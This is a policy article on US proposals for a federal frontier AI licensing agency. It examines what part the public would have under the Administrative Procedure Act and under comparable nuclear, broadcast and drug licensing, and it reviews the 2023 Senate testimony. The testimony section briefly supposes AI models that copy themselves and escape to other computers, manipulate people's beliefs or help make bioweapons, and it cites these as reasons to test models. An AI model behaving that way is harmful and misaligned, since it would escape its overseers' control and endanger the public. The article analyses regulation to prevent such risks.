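# Proposals for a Federal Frontier AI Licensing Agency and Their Public Participation Provisions

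## What a federal license is and how outsiders take part in licensing

A federal frontier AI licensing agency would be a US government body whose permission companies would legally need before building or releasing the most capable AI models. The United States has no such agency. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for one in May 2023. Since then, senators, companies and advocacy groups have proposed various designs, some with a new commission and others with an office in an existing department. Congress had enacted none of them by December 2026.

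Federal licensing is old and common. A utility needs a license to run a nuclear reactor, a television station needs one to broadcast, and a drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine. In each case, officials rule on a company's application, and outsiders such as the reactor's neighbours, the station's viewers or the drug's patients have a stake in the result. Their rights are very unequal. A reactor's neighbour can demand a hearing and become a party to the case, while a patient may have no official way to learn that an application exists. Most of the difference comes from the wording of each statute, so finding out what an AI licensing bill offers the public means checking it for particular words and knowing which rules apply when those words are missing.

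### License, registration and approval before release

A *license* is government permission that a company must have to lawfully develop or release a model, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. Under a *registration* law, a company must give an agency information about its model, but the agency cannot refuse permission. An *approval before release* rule bars a company from deploying a model until the government has reviewed it. Legislators sometimes write such rules without using the word "license."

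The proposals concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters usually apply the law to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a *compute threshold*, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that figure to decide which developers had to report to the Commerce Department, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold is convenient because a company can estimate before training whether its model will exceed it. But as training methods improve, models below the threshold may be able to do what only models above it could do before. Some drafters therefore let an agency change the threshold, which gives the agency power over which companies the law covers.

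The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general 1946 law on how federal agencies act, defines "license" broadly. In the National Archives' online text of the statute, *Administrative Procedure Act*, the term covers a permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". Approval before release is therefore a license under the APA, even if a bill's sponsors call it something else. Registration is less clear. The definition lists it, but the closing phrase suggests that each listed item is a form of permission, and a duty to file papers that no official can reject is not obviously one.

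A bill can give licensing decisions to an independent commission, an office inside a department, or the president. Independent commissions such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have five members who serve fixed terms, and no more than three may come from one party. An office inside a department, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the Department of Health and Human Services, answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) applies to both, since it defines an agency as any authority of the government "whether or not it is within or subject to review by another agency". The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Act does not apply to the president personally, so a bill that gives a power to the president rather than to an official under him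 puts that power outside the Act.

Commissions have also become less independent of the White House. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, extended White House review of significant rules to independent agencies, and dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without stating a cause. A bill creating an AI commission would therefore give it less protection from White House control now than the same text would have in 2023.

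### What the Administrative Procedure Act adds by default

An agency with licensing power writes general rules, such as which models need a license and which tests they must pass. It then decides individual applications, which the APA classes as *adjudication*. Outsiders have much stronger rights to take part in rulemaking than in adjudication.

Agencies make rules by default through *notice and comment*, under section 553. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and cites its legal authority. Under Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), it must then let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider them, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts have read this to require the agency to answer significant comments. Nobody has to prove a special stake to comment. Interested persons may also petition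 an agency at any time to issue, change or repeal a rule.

Several exceptions bear on AI. Section 553 does not apply to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", which is the nearest thing in the Act to a national security exception but is narrower. A civilian agency that checks whether a chatbot helps people make pathogens is not obviously performing a military function. The foreign affairs part has been read more broadly, though. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *"Foreign Affairs" Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025) reports that the Secretary of State determined that all federal efforts to control transfers of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across the border are a foreign affairs function under the APA. NAFSA, an association for international education, says the determination was published on March 14, 2025.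 A rule on which foreigners may use a model, or obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would easily fit that description. A rule on release inside the United States fits less well, although anything a company releases online crosses the border the same day. A court would still have to decide whether the Secretary had read the statute correctly. A recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, once proposed limiting the exception to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret. The 2023 text of Section 553 still has the old, wider wording.

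An agency may also skip public comment when it finds "good cause", or when it issues policy statements or rules of its own procedure. Rules of procedure determine who gets a hearing and what the hearing is for. In April 2026 the NRC used the procedural exception to change its licensing hearings without asking for comment.

License decisions follow different procedures. Section 554 of the APA (National Archives text) requires a formal hearing only where another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Harrington and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a Congressional Research Service report, that this hearing resembles a trial. Parties present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, an administrative law judge with unusual independence from the agency presides, and the decision must contain findings and conclusions.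 The great majority of agency decisions are much less formal. Where a statute says "hearing" without "on the record", Harrington and Sheffner found that courts often deferred to the agency's own reading. That finding is now dated, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. A drafter who wants a trial-type hearing would do well to write "on the record" into the statute.

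Even those words may not guarantee a trial-type hearing on an AI license. Section 554 has an exception for military and foreign affairs functions, and another for proceedings in which the decision rests "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". Under a common view of frontier AI licensing, the government would test a model and license it on the results. If the test alone decides the matter, section 554 does not require the hearing. The usual separation between an agency's investigators and its decision-makers also does not apply to initial licenses, so the staff who examined the application may advise the people who rule on it.

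Everything else is *informal adjudication*, for which the APA has only a few provisions. Under section 555(b), an interested person may appear before an agency "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits". The Department of Justice (1947), in the Attorney General's Manual on the Act, explained that an agency need not give notice of its plans or invite anyone to take part, and has to make room only for people who ask. Those people should get at least one chance to speak with an official who can decide the matter or make recommendations on it. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act* still treats the Manual as the principal guide to the statute. Section 555(e) requires an agency that denies an interested person's written request to say so promptly and give brief reasons.

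Section 558 is the APA's only provision specifically about licenses, and it mostly protects the company. Before revoking a license, an agency must give the licensee written notice and a chance to comply, except in cases of willful misconduct or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. On new applications, according to the National Archives text, the agency must proceed within a reasonable time and "with due regard" for interested parties and adversely affected persons. That phrase does not give outsiders a right to become parties to the proceeding.

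### Why courts will not add a hearing

Two Supreme Court decisions make it hard for judges to require outside scrutiny of licensing decisions, even though deciding about a dangerous technology without it may seem unfair.

The first case began in 1971, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, opposed an operating license for a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The group got the hearing that the Atomic Energy Act entitled it to, but the licensing board refused to consider the hazards of reprocessing spent fuel and disposing of the waste. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, then took up the fuel question in a separate rulemaking without full trial procedures. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Commission had done more than section 553 requires, but still found the proceedings inadequate and threw out the rule.

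In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), seven justices reversed the appeals court without dissent. Justice Rehnquist wrote that section 553 generally sets "the maximum procedural requirements" that Congress was willing to let courts impose on rulemaking. Agencies may add procedures, but courts may require extra ones only in circumstances he called "extremely rare". He reasoned that the 1946 Act was a hard-fought political settlement that judges should not reopen, and that agencies know better than judges which procedures suit their industries. The case went back to the appeals court, which could still review whether the evidence before the Commission justified the rule.

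In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle of *Vermont Yankee* from rules to individual decisions. A federal pension insurer had ordered LTV, a steel company in bankruptcy, to take back pension plans that the insurer had earlier terminated. The appeals court objected that the insurer had not shown LTV the material behind its decision, given it an adequate chance to respond, or explained its reasoning against ascertainable standards. The Supreme Court found nothing in the pension statute or the APA that gave LTV those rights, and held that section 555 of the APA sets the minimum procedures for informal adjudication.

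The order bound LTV itself, which had billions of dollars at stake. A critic contesting someone else's license has a weaker claim than LTV did. The Court left open whether the Constitution's guarantee of due process applied, because LTV had not relied on it. That guarantee protects people whose own life, liberty or property the government takes, and in a licensing case that person will normally be the applicant.

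An agency must still explain its decision well enough for a court to judge whether it was arbitrary, and a court that cannot tell may send the matter back for more explanation. An outsider who gets into court may therefore win a better explanation, or sometimes a reversal, but not a hearing that Congress did not require. The wording of a licensing bill matters because the agency will settle any questions about participation that the bill leaves open.

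### Reactors, broadcasters and drugs

Congress has given outsiders very different roles in different licensing laws, and the Atomic Energy Act is the most generous. Under section 189 (42 U.S.C. 2239), the NRC must grant a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding, and must admit that person as a party. As an *intervenor*, the person can raise issues, submit evidence and appeal. The NRC must hold a hearing on an application to build a reactor even if nobody objects.

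The right to a hearing has always had conditions. A petitioner must show an interest and at least one admissible *contention*, a specific dispute with the application. In the companion case that the Supreme Court decided with *Vermont Yankee*, intervenors complained that the Commission set its threshold too high by requiring a showing sufficient for reasonable minds to inquire further. The justices thought this was well within the agency's discretion. A petitioner who is turned away can now also lose the chance to challenge the license in court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court held that Texas and a landowner could not challenge a license for storing nuclear waste because neither had become a party before the agency. Texas had submitted comments, which did not make it a party, and the NRC had denied the landowner's request to intervene.

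Since late 2025 the NRC has rewritten much of this procedure under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which Congress passed to speed up reactor licensing, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. It first issued a rule, effective on publication, that rescinded some of its adjudicatory rules as inconsistent with statute or duplicative, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), the agency reasoned that section 189 requires a hearing on certain applications but no particular findings or format. It therefore eliminated the environmental findings that presiding officers had been making under rules dating from 1972, and declared that its rules for adjudications do not govern mandatory hearings. A policy statement then reorganized these hearings around early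 public participation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The change covers applications already under review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026).

That could be an improvement, since a public session early in a review may influence it more than a formality at the end. But it also shows that requiring a "hearing" without specifying its form guarantees little. Congress never repealed the mandatory reactor hearing, yet within a few months the agency had turned it into a different kind of proceeding.

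The NRC has also changed contested hearings, which are held at the request of outsiders. It published the new rule on November 3, 2026, and the rule applies to proceedings announced on or after December 3. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three hearing tracks based on an application's complexity. The agency expects standard and focused hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest hearings to take less than six. The test for who may take part is unchanged, but petitioners must now name the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether the application addresses it inadequately or omits it. The rule also eliminates the "hearing file" that NRC staff used to compile for the parties.

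The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports a change in timing that may matter more. A hearing will now start as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the rule "preserves public participation". It does so formally, but an intervenor may have to argue her case before the staff's full safety evaluation exists, which favours the applicant, who already has the technical documents. A July 2026 proposal would also confine the NRC's environmental reviews largely to radiological effects, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026) explains. Intervenors would then have fewer subjects to raise.

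The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put its contested-hearing rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, through notice and comment, with comments due April 2, 2026. It then dropped two proposals that would have affected small groups without a legal budget. One would have barred non-lawyers from representing organizations, and the other would have made petitioners argue the merits before a ruling on whether their contention was admissible. The public had no chance to comment on the April rule on mandatory hearings.

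Broadcasting law is a middle case. Under section 309(d) of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 309(d)), any "party in interest" may file a petition to deny an application for a station license or its renewal. The petition must contain specific facts, supported by an affidavit from someone with personal knowledge, showing that a grant would be inconsistent with the public interest. The applicant may reply. The FCC must hold a hearing if the filings raise a substantial and material question of fact, or if it cannot for any other reason find that a grant would serve the public interest. Otherwise it may grant the license without a hearing, but it must address the petition's substantial issues in a written statement. A petitioner who loses can appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

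For decades "party in interest" meant rival stations and people with an economic or technical complaint. Then the United Church of Christ and local viewers opposed the license renewal of WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, which they accused of discriminating against Black viewers. In 1966 the appeals court ruled that responsible representatives of the listening public could take part, although Congress had not changed the statute. A phrase like "party in interest" in an AI bill could likewise start narrow, and it might take years of litigation to widen it.

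Under section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 355), nobody may market a new drug without FDA approval. Before refusing an application, the FDA must offer the applicant a hearing, and an applicant who loses may appeal to a federal appeals court. The section gives no matching right to a patient or doctor who thinks the drug is unsafe. The FDA generally does not confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public.

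Outsiders have some ways to take part in drug licensing. The FDA often puts a new drug before an advisory committee of outside experts, whose meetings include time for the public to speak, though the agency can reject the committee's advice. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act or refrain from acting. After it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency publishes its scientific reviews with trade secrets removed. These are often detailed, and in this respect drug law serves the public rather well. Outsiders can also sue in principle, but *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how hard that is. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that doctors who objected to the FDA's relaxed rules for an abortion drug could not sue, because they neither prescribed nor used it and could not show that the agency had injured them.

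### One critic under three AI laws

Suppose a company applies for a license to release a new frontier model. A microbiologist at a small nonprofit tested the company's previous model and found that it gave too much help with dangerous pathogens. She expects the new one to be worse, and she wants the government to refuse the license or attach conditions.

Under a nuclear-style law, an outsider would learn of a license application from a notice in the Federal Register, which would also explain how to request a hearing. She would first have to show that her interest may be affected, which could be difficult. The NRC has long presumed such an interest for people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor. An AI model's risks fall on everyone regardless of where they live, so an agency that reads the phrase strictly could conclude that they fall on nobody in particular. Unless Congress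 specified who qualifies, the agency would decide this in its first few cases.

If she passes, she needs a contention, meaning a specific objection to the application. A general claim that the model is dangerous will fail, but a claim that the application omits the pathogen evaluation required by the agency's rules might succeed. If she thinks the required evaluation is a bad one, she is probably in the wrong proceeding, since the NRC does not normally let parties challenge its rules in a licensing case, and an AI agency could follow the same practice. She should have raised that objection in comments when the agency was writing the rule.

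Once admitted to the hearing, the outsider can file expert testimony, see some of the company's documents (perhaps under an order not to disclose them) and contest its evidence. Nuclear-style licensing would not guarantee her access to the AI model to run her own tests. As a party, she can appeal a loss within the agency and then in court. But companies release new frontier models several times a year, and a hearing on the NRC's new standard timetable could last longer than the model stays on the market. A company updating a licensed model might not have to wait for the hearing. Congress amended section 189 in the 1980s to let the NRC put some license amendments into effect before the hearing if it finds no significant hazard.

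Under a drug-style law, an outside researcher may hear of the application only if the company announces it. She can send the agency her earlier test results or file a petition on a public docket, but the agency may or may not read these closely. If it convenes an advisory committee, she gets a few minutes to speak. If officials lean towards refusal, the company can ask for a hearing, but she has no right to take part as an opponent. After an approval, she can read the published reviews and see which tests the agency relied on. That is likely to be more than a losing intervenor could lawfully share from confidential documents. To sue, she must show that the approval harms her personally, and after the *Alliance* decision a general fear of misuse is unlikely to be enough.

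The third law bars anyone from releasing a covered model without a license from a new office in the Commerce Department, and leaves procedure to the office. Outsiders have a real opportunity to influence that procedure at the start, when the office proposes its rules and, unless an exception applies, takes public comment. They could press for published applications and a right to intervene. The office may grant both, but under *Vermont Yankee* no court will require it to.

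An outsider may not hear about a license application when it arrives. If she does, she can write to the office and ask for a meeting under section 555(b), which an official may decline on the ground that public business does not permit it. If the office turns down a written request, she should get a short explanation under section 555(e). She can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the office can withhold trade secrets and classified material, which might make up most of the file in a frontier AI case. Harrington and Sheffner note that the APA creates a presumption in favour of judicial review of final agency decisions, including informal ones, so she can try to sue. She would have to show an injury, and the most she can expect is a ruling that the office explained its decision poorly.

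If she later discovers that the released model does what she feared, she can report it under any of the three laws and ask the agency to suspend or revoke the license. It would be harder to make the agency act, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that an agency's refusal to take enforcement action is presumptively beyond judicial review. The company, by contrast, would normally be entitled to notice and a chance to correct the problem before it lost its license.

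### Seven questions to put to a proposal

Each proposal since 2023 can be read against the same seven participation questions.

1. **Is there a license that can be refused?** The answer is yes only if an official can refuse, and the company may then not lawfully go ahead, or can later withdraw the permission. A duty to report is not a license, even with heavy fines behind it.

2. **Who decides, and how independently?** The candidates are a commission, an office in a department, or the president. It also matters who can dismiss the decision-makers and whether the White House reviews their rules.

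3. **Must rules and thresholds go to public comment?** Section 553 normally requires it. A bill can take the requirement away by exempting the agency, by giving the power to the president, or by treating the whole subject as a military or foreign affairs function.

4. **Is each application published for comment?** No general law requires this, so a bill without such a provision leaves the matter to the agency.

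5. **Can an outsider demand a hearing or intervene?** The decisive words are those that say who qualifies, such as "any person whose interest may be affected" or "party in interest", and whether the decision must be "on the record".

6. **Can an outsider appeal or sue?** Without special provision an outsider has only the APA's general right of review and must show a personal injury. Some statutes add a clause under which citizens may sue; others limit review to the parties, or bar it.

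7. **What is published?** The possibilities run from the bare fact that a license exists to the application, the test results and the agency's reasons for its decision.

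## The 2023 Senate testimony: industry leaders ask for a licensing agency

Altman made his request on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a computer-generated imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Two other witnesses testified: Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

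In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, says he cannot recall large companies ever before coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The witnesses answered in seven-minute rounds with frequent interruptions, so their words should not be read as a draft statute. But Blumenthal said he intended the hearings to "write the rules of AI", and several of the ideas appeared in later bills.

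### Altman's three versions

Altman phrased his proposal in three different ways for the hearing. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he wrote that the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. He did not mention a new agency. Because he wrote "or", Congress could have passed a registration law without licenses and claimed to have followed his advice.

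Altman was more tentative in his spoken opening, saying that the government "might consider" licensing and testing, and he no longer mentioned registration. He dropped the hedging when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the license away. He would also create safety standards, including specific tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape to other computers. Finally, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who would say whether the model met the standards.

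Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the senator recommendations of qualified people. This exchange was the closest the hearing came to discussing who would run the agency. The offer was probably just a courtesy, but it meant that a future licensee would be suggesting candidates to run the agency.

Altman was less sure which models should need a license. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him what the law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest test, though the number would have to change, and to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

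The second example is narrow, but the first could cover a great many models. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, which suggests that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, might already have qualified. Yet he told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do at the time. An agency would have had to choose between these readings in its first rulemaking, and the choice would have determined whether it had any licensees.

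He was clearer about who should be left alone. Smaller companies, open-source projects and independent researchers should work under a lighter framework, he said, and the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. (Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be a mistake.)

### Marcus's review and IBM's objection

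Marcus agreed that there should be an agency. Altman's written testimony covered both the development and the release of a model, but Marcus would have let research continue and required a license only for deployment at very large scale. He repeatedly cited the figure of 100 million people. Before a company introduced a product to that many users, he told Kennedy, there had to be "a safety review like we use with the FDA". The company would have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would judge it. After release, a "nimble monitoring agency" would watch the product and could recall it. He also suggested releasing products to a million or ten million people first, so that problems would show up while they were still small.

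The number of users is easier to check than a capability, but it misses some of the risks that worried Marcus. He gave Hirono the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model access the internet and source code with little supervision. Someone outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released ChatGPT plugins. Marcus thought an external agency should be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before a release like that, however few users it had.

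Marcus proposed a Cabinet-level organization to make the decisions, because the risks were many and each existing agency would see only some of them. He also wanted an international agency. His plan, like the drug law it was modeled on, gave the public no right to contest an approval. The outsiders he wanted to involve were independent scientists, who would have access to systems before their wide release so that they could take part directly in evaluating solutions. He did not think everyone in the general public had to know what was in a model, provided an enforcement body could examine the system and its data and run tests.

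Montgomery was the one witness against a new agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies deploying AI in those uses would assess its impact, test it for bias and attest that they had done so. Consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine and a way to reach a real person. She also disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals in her prepared remarks, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*.

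Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Christina Montgomery of IBM whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said. Asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes". She made her best argument later, telling Chris Coons of Delaware that regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new body could delay action on harms that were already happening. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Near the end, Cory Booker of New Jersey asked if she could envision a need for a specialised agency in addition to the existing ones, and she said "absolutely". By then her objection was mostly about what Congress should do first, although her answer to Booker was so general that IBM could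 have opposed almost any particular bill without contradicting it.

IBM's approach did not involve licenses, so there would have been no applications for anyone to contest. It offered individual consumers more than Altman's plan did, including notice and a human to complain to, but nothing to people worried about a model as a whole.

### The companies' own papers

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever about AI far beyond the models of 2023. They proposed an international authority rather than a federal agency, writing that the most advanced efforts would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover efforts above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require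 audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a system. In the meantime, countries could adopt the same rules separately. The three opposed such regulation below the threshold, including burdens such as licenses and audits.

The OpenAI post is the only text from that spring in which a company asked for the public, as distinct from experts, to have power over the strongest systems. The founders wrote that the governance of those systems and decisions about deploying them needed strong public oversight, and that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI. They admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. Within days, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave, such as how they should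 answer questions on which people disagree. The grants did not cover decisions about whether a company may release a particular model, and OpenAI took its commitment to public oversight of those decisions no further than the blog post.

At the hearing, Altman told Booker that the values built into AI systems must "come very broadly from society". He went further in his written testimony, where he said that everyone affected by the technology should have "a significant say" in how it develops, but he was explaining why OpenAI releases its models gradually. Using a product gives people experience of it, and perhaps some influence on the next version, but the company decides how to use what it learns.

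On May 25, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a much more detailed proposal, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, divided the industry into applications, models and data centers. Existing agencies and courts would apply existing law to applications. A new agency would license highly capable models and the data centers that run them. Microsoft treated training compute as a workable first measure of which models were highly capable, though an imperfect and temporary one. It expected government and industry to work out a better definition together.

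The license would cover deployment. A developer would notify the government before a large training run, assess the risks, test the model with internal and external experts, and share the results. Once licensed, it would have to keep monitoring the model and report unexpected problems. AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would run only in licensed data centers, to provide a second place from which to stop it. Data center operators would have to meet security standards and, for the most powerful systems, know who their customers are.

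Smith presented this plan to Blumenthal's subcommittee on September 12, 2023. He supported an independent agency and licenses for advanced models in high-risk settings, but warned that licensing could not deal with every problem AI would raise. He also endorsed the legislative framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had released four days earlier.

Microsoft's proposed license had more parts than any other that year. Nearly all of them connected the company with the regulator through notices, test results, and continuing reports, and one stated aim was a close flow of information between the two. For the public, Microsoft promised an annual report on its own AI practices and asked for academic researchers and nonprofits to get better access to computing power. Both measures are useful, and a university with its own computing power can check more of a company's claims. But the public would not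 learn from either measure that a license application was pending.

### The July hearing: tests, licenses for people, and recalls

The subcommittee met again on July 25, four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. In the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal praises the commitments but calls them unspecific and unenforceable. By then he had decided that the country needed an agency. He called for a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development; testing and audits by outsiders or, preferably, the new agency; limits on some uses; and access to data for researchers. He cared less about the agency's name than about its enforcement power and funding. In May he had warned that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" if the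 agencies lacked expertise.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a testing requirement that would have much the same effect as a license, though he did not call it one. His main concern was the misuse of biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could contribute to it, and had found that existing tools could supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the specialised knowledge needed to produce bioweapons. He saw a substantial risk that models would supply the rest within two to three years. He said new and more powerful models should therefore have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, including tests by third parties and national security experts in government.

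Amodei's opening statement does not use the words "license" or "agency", but a rule that no model may reach the public until it has passed a government-backed test is approval before release. This design would also give outsiders the weakest claim to a hearing, because the APA makes an exception for decisions that rest solely on tests, and the involvement of national security experts could keep some of the results from the public. Amodei himself warned that nobody yet knew how to test these systems reliably and that some bad behaviours would appear only after wide release. He later told Blumenthal that without money for the science of measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

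That admission is a reason not to rely on a test alone. If the tests are immature, someone has to judge how much a pass means, and people outside the company and the agency may be able to help. Amodei himself recommended funding the measurement work, both at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, and through a proposed national research computing resource that would let more researchers study the risks.

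Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, explicitly called for licensing people and organizations, which is closer to licensing pilots than aircraft. Licensees would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and would have to allow independent audits, and regulators would restrict systems with unacceptable levels of risk. He wanted national and international rules to be coordinated, but his opening did not specify who would make the decisions in the United States. He guessed that the right regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100, which he presented as his own calculation without showing how he reached it. As a trustworthy check, he suggested academic researchers, many of whom have no commercial ties and all of whom have a reputation to protect.

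Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he supported third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body. He argued at most length for forced recalls. If a system broke one of a short list of rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, the company would have to withdraw it until it could show that this would not happen again. His reason was that companies pursuing general AI were receiving, by estimates he had seen, about $10 billion a month, which he thought no government body could match. A licensing agency that has to find the dangers itself is therefore likely to fail. Under a recall rule, a company that doesn't understand its system well enough to show that a violation won't recur must keep it off the market, and so has a reason to redesign it.

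A recall is limited because it comes after release, and a model whose weights are already public cannot be withdrawn. Bengio was concerned about this and suggested that governments stop companies from openly releasing more large pretrained models.

### Licensing as one option

That summer, the research paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. The paper had 24 authors from research institutes, universities and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is difficult to stop people from misusing a deployed model, and models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release.

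"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed that regulators first get standards, then visibility through registration and reporting, and then a way to make companies comply. Licensing is one of three options for that last step. Companies could instead certify themselves voluntarily, or a supervisory authority could be given power to investigate and fine them. Under licensing, the law would forbid deploying a model, and possibly also training one, without a license. The paper argues that a fine comes only after the harm, so if one release could cause a catastrophe, a government may want to be able to block it beforehand. It also warns that licensing could slow innovation, require expertise that a regulator would have to acquire, and lead to regulatory capture. It considers licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where weaker methods would probably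 fail.

Outsiders would have more to contest in a deployment license than in a training license, a difference none of the 2023 proposals dwelt on. Before release, a critic could dispute the finished model's test results if she were allowed to see them. Before training there is only a plan, so she could argue about the company's security or its record, but hardly about what the model will do, because the company does not know either.

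Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders to scrutinize models before release, and experts to lead a standards-writing process with many kinds of participants. They also wrote that wider public discussion would be needed. Their position on public participation was close to Altman's, although they had thought through the rest of their proposal more carefully.

### Experts, stakeholders and plaintiffs

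At the May hearing, nobody proposed letting outsiders demand a hearing on a license, intervene in the proceeding, or comment on an application or a rule, although the senators cited agencies where the law provides such rights. Graham and Peter Welch of Vermont both compared an AI license to a license for a nuclear reactor, and Altman called Welch's comparison "a great analogy". Hirono asked whether the witnesses had the Federal Communications Commission in mind. The speakers drew on these agencies' power to grant and revoke licenses, but not on the rights of people living near a reactor or watching a television station to take part in licensing. The July witnesses' opening statements do not mention such rights either.

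When Blumenthal said in May that he hoped the public would participate, he meant in the subcommittee's own hearings. The printed record of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing includes letters from engineering societies, a consumer advocacy group, a trade association and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, as well as a report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy that takes up more than 1,200 pages. Blumenthal kept the record open for a week for further submissions. None of the licensing plans the senators heard would have given an applicant's critics a similar opportunity.

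The witnesses proposed expert review instead of public participation. Nearly all of them wanted audits or tests by someone other than the company. An independent auditor can find things that a company missed or hid, and would probably do more to catch a dangerous model than public comments would. But under Altman's plan, auditors would only have reported whether a model met thresholds set by others, with no way to appeal if they thought those thresholds were too low. He also did not say who would choose or pay the auditors.

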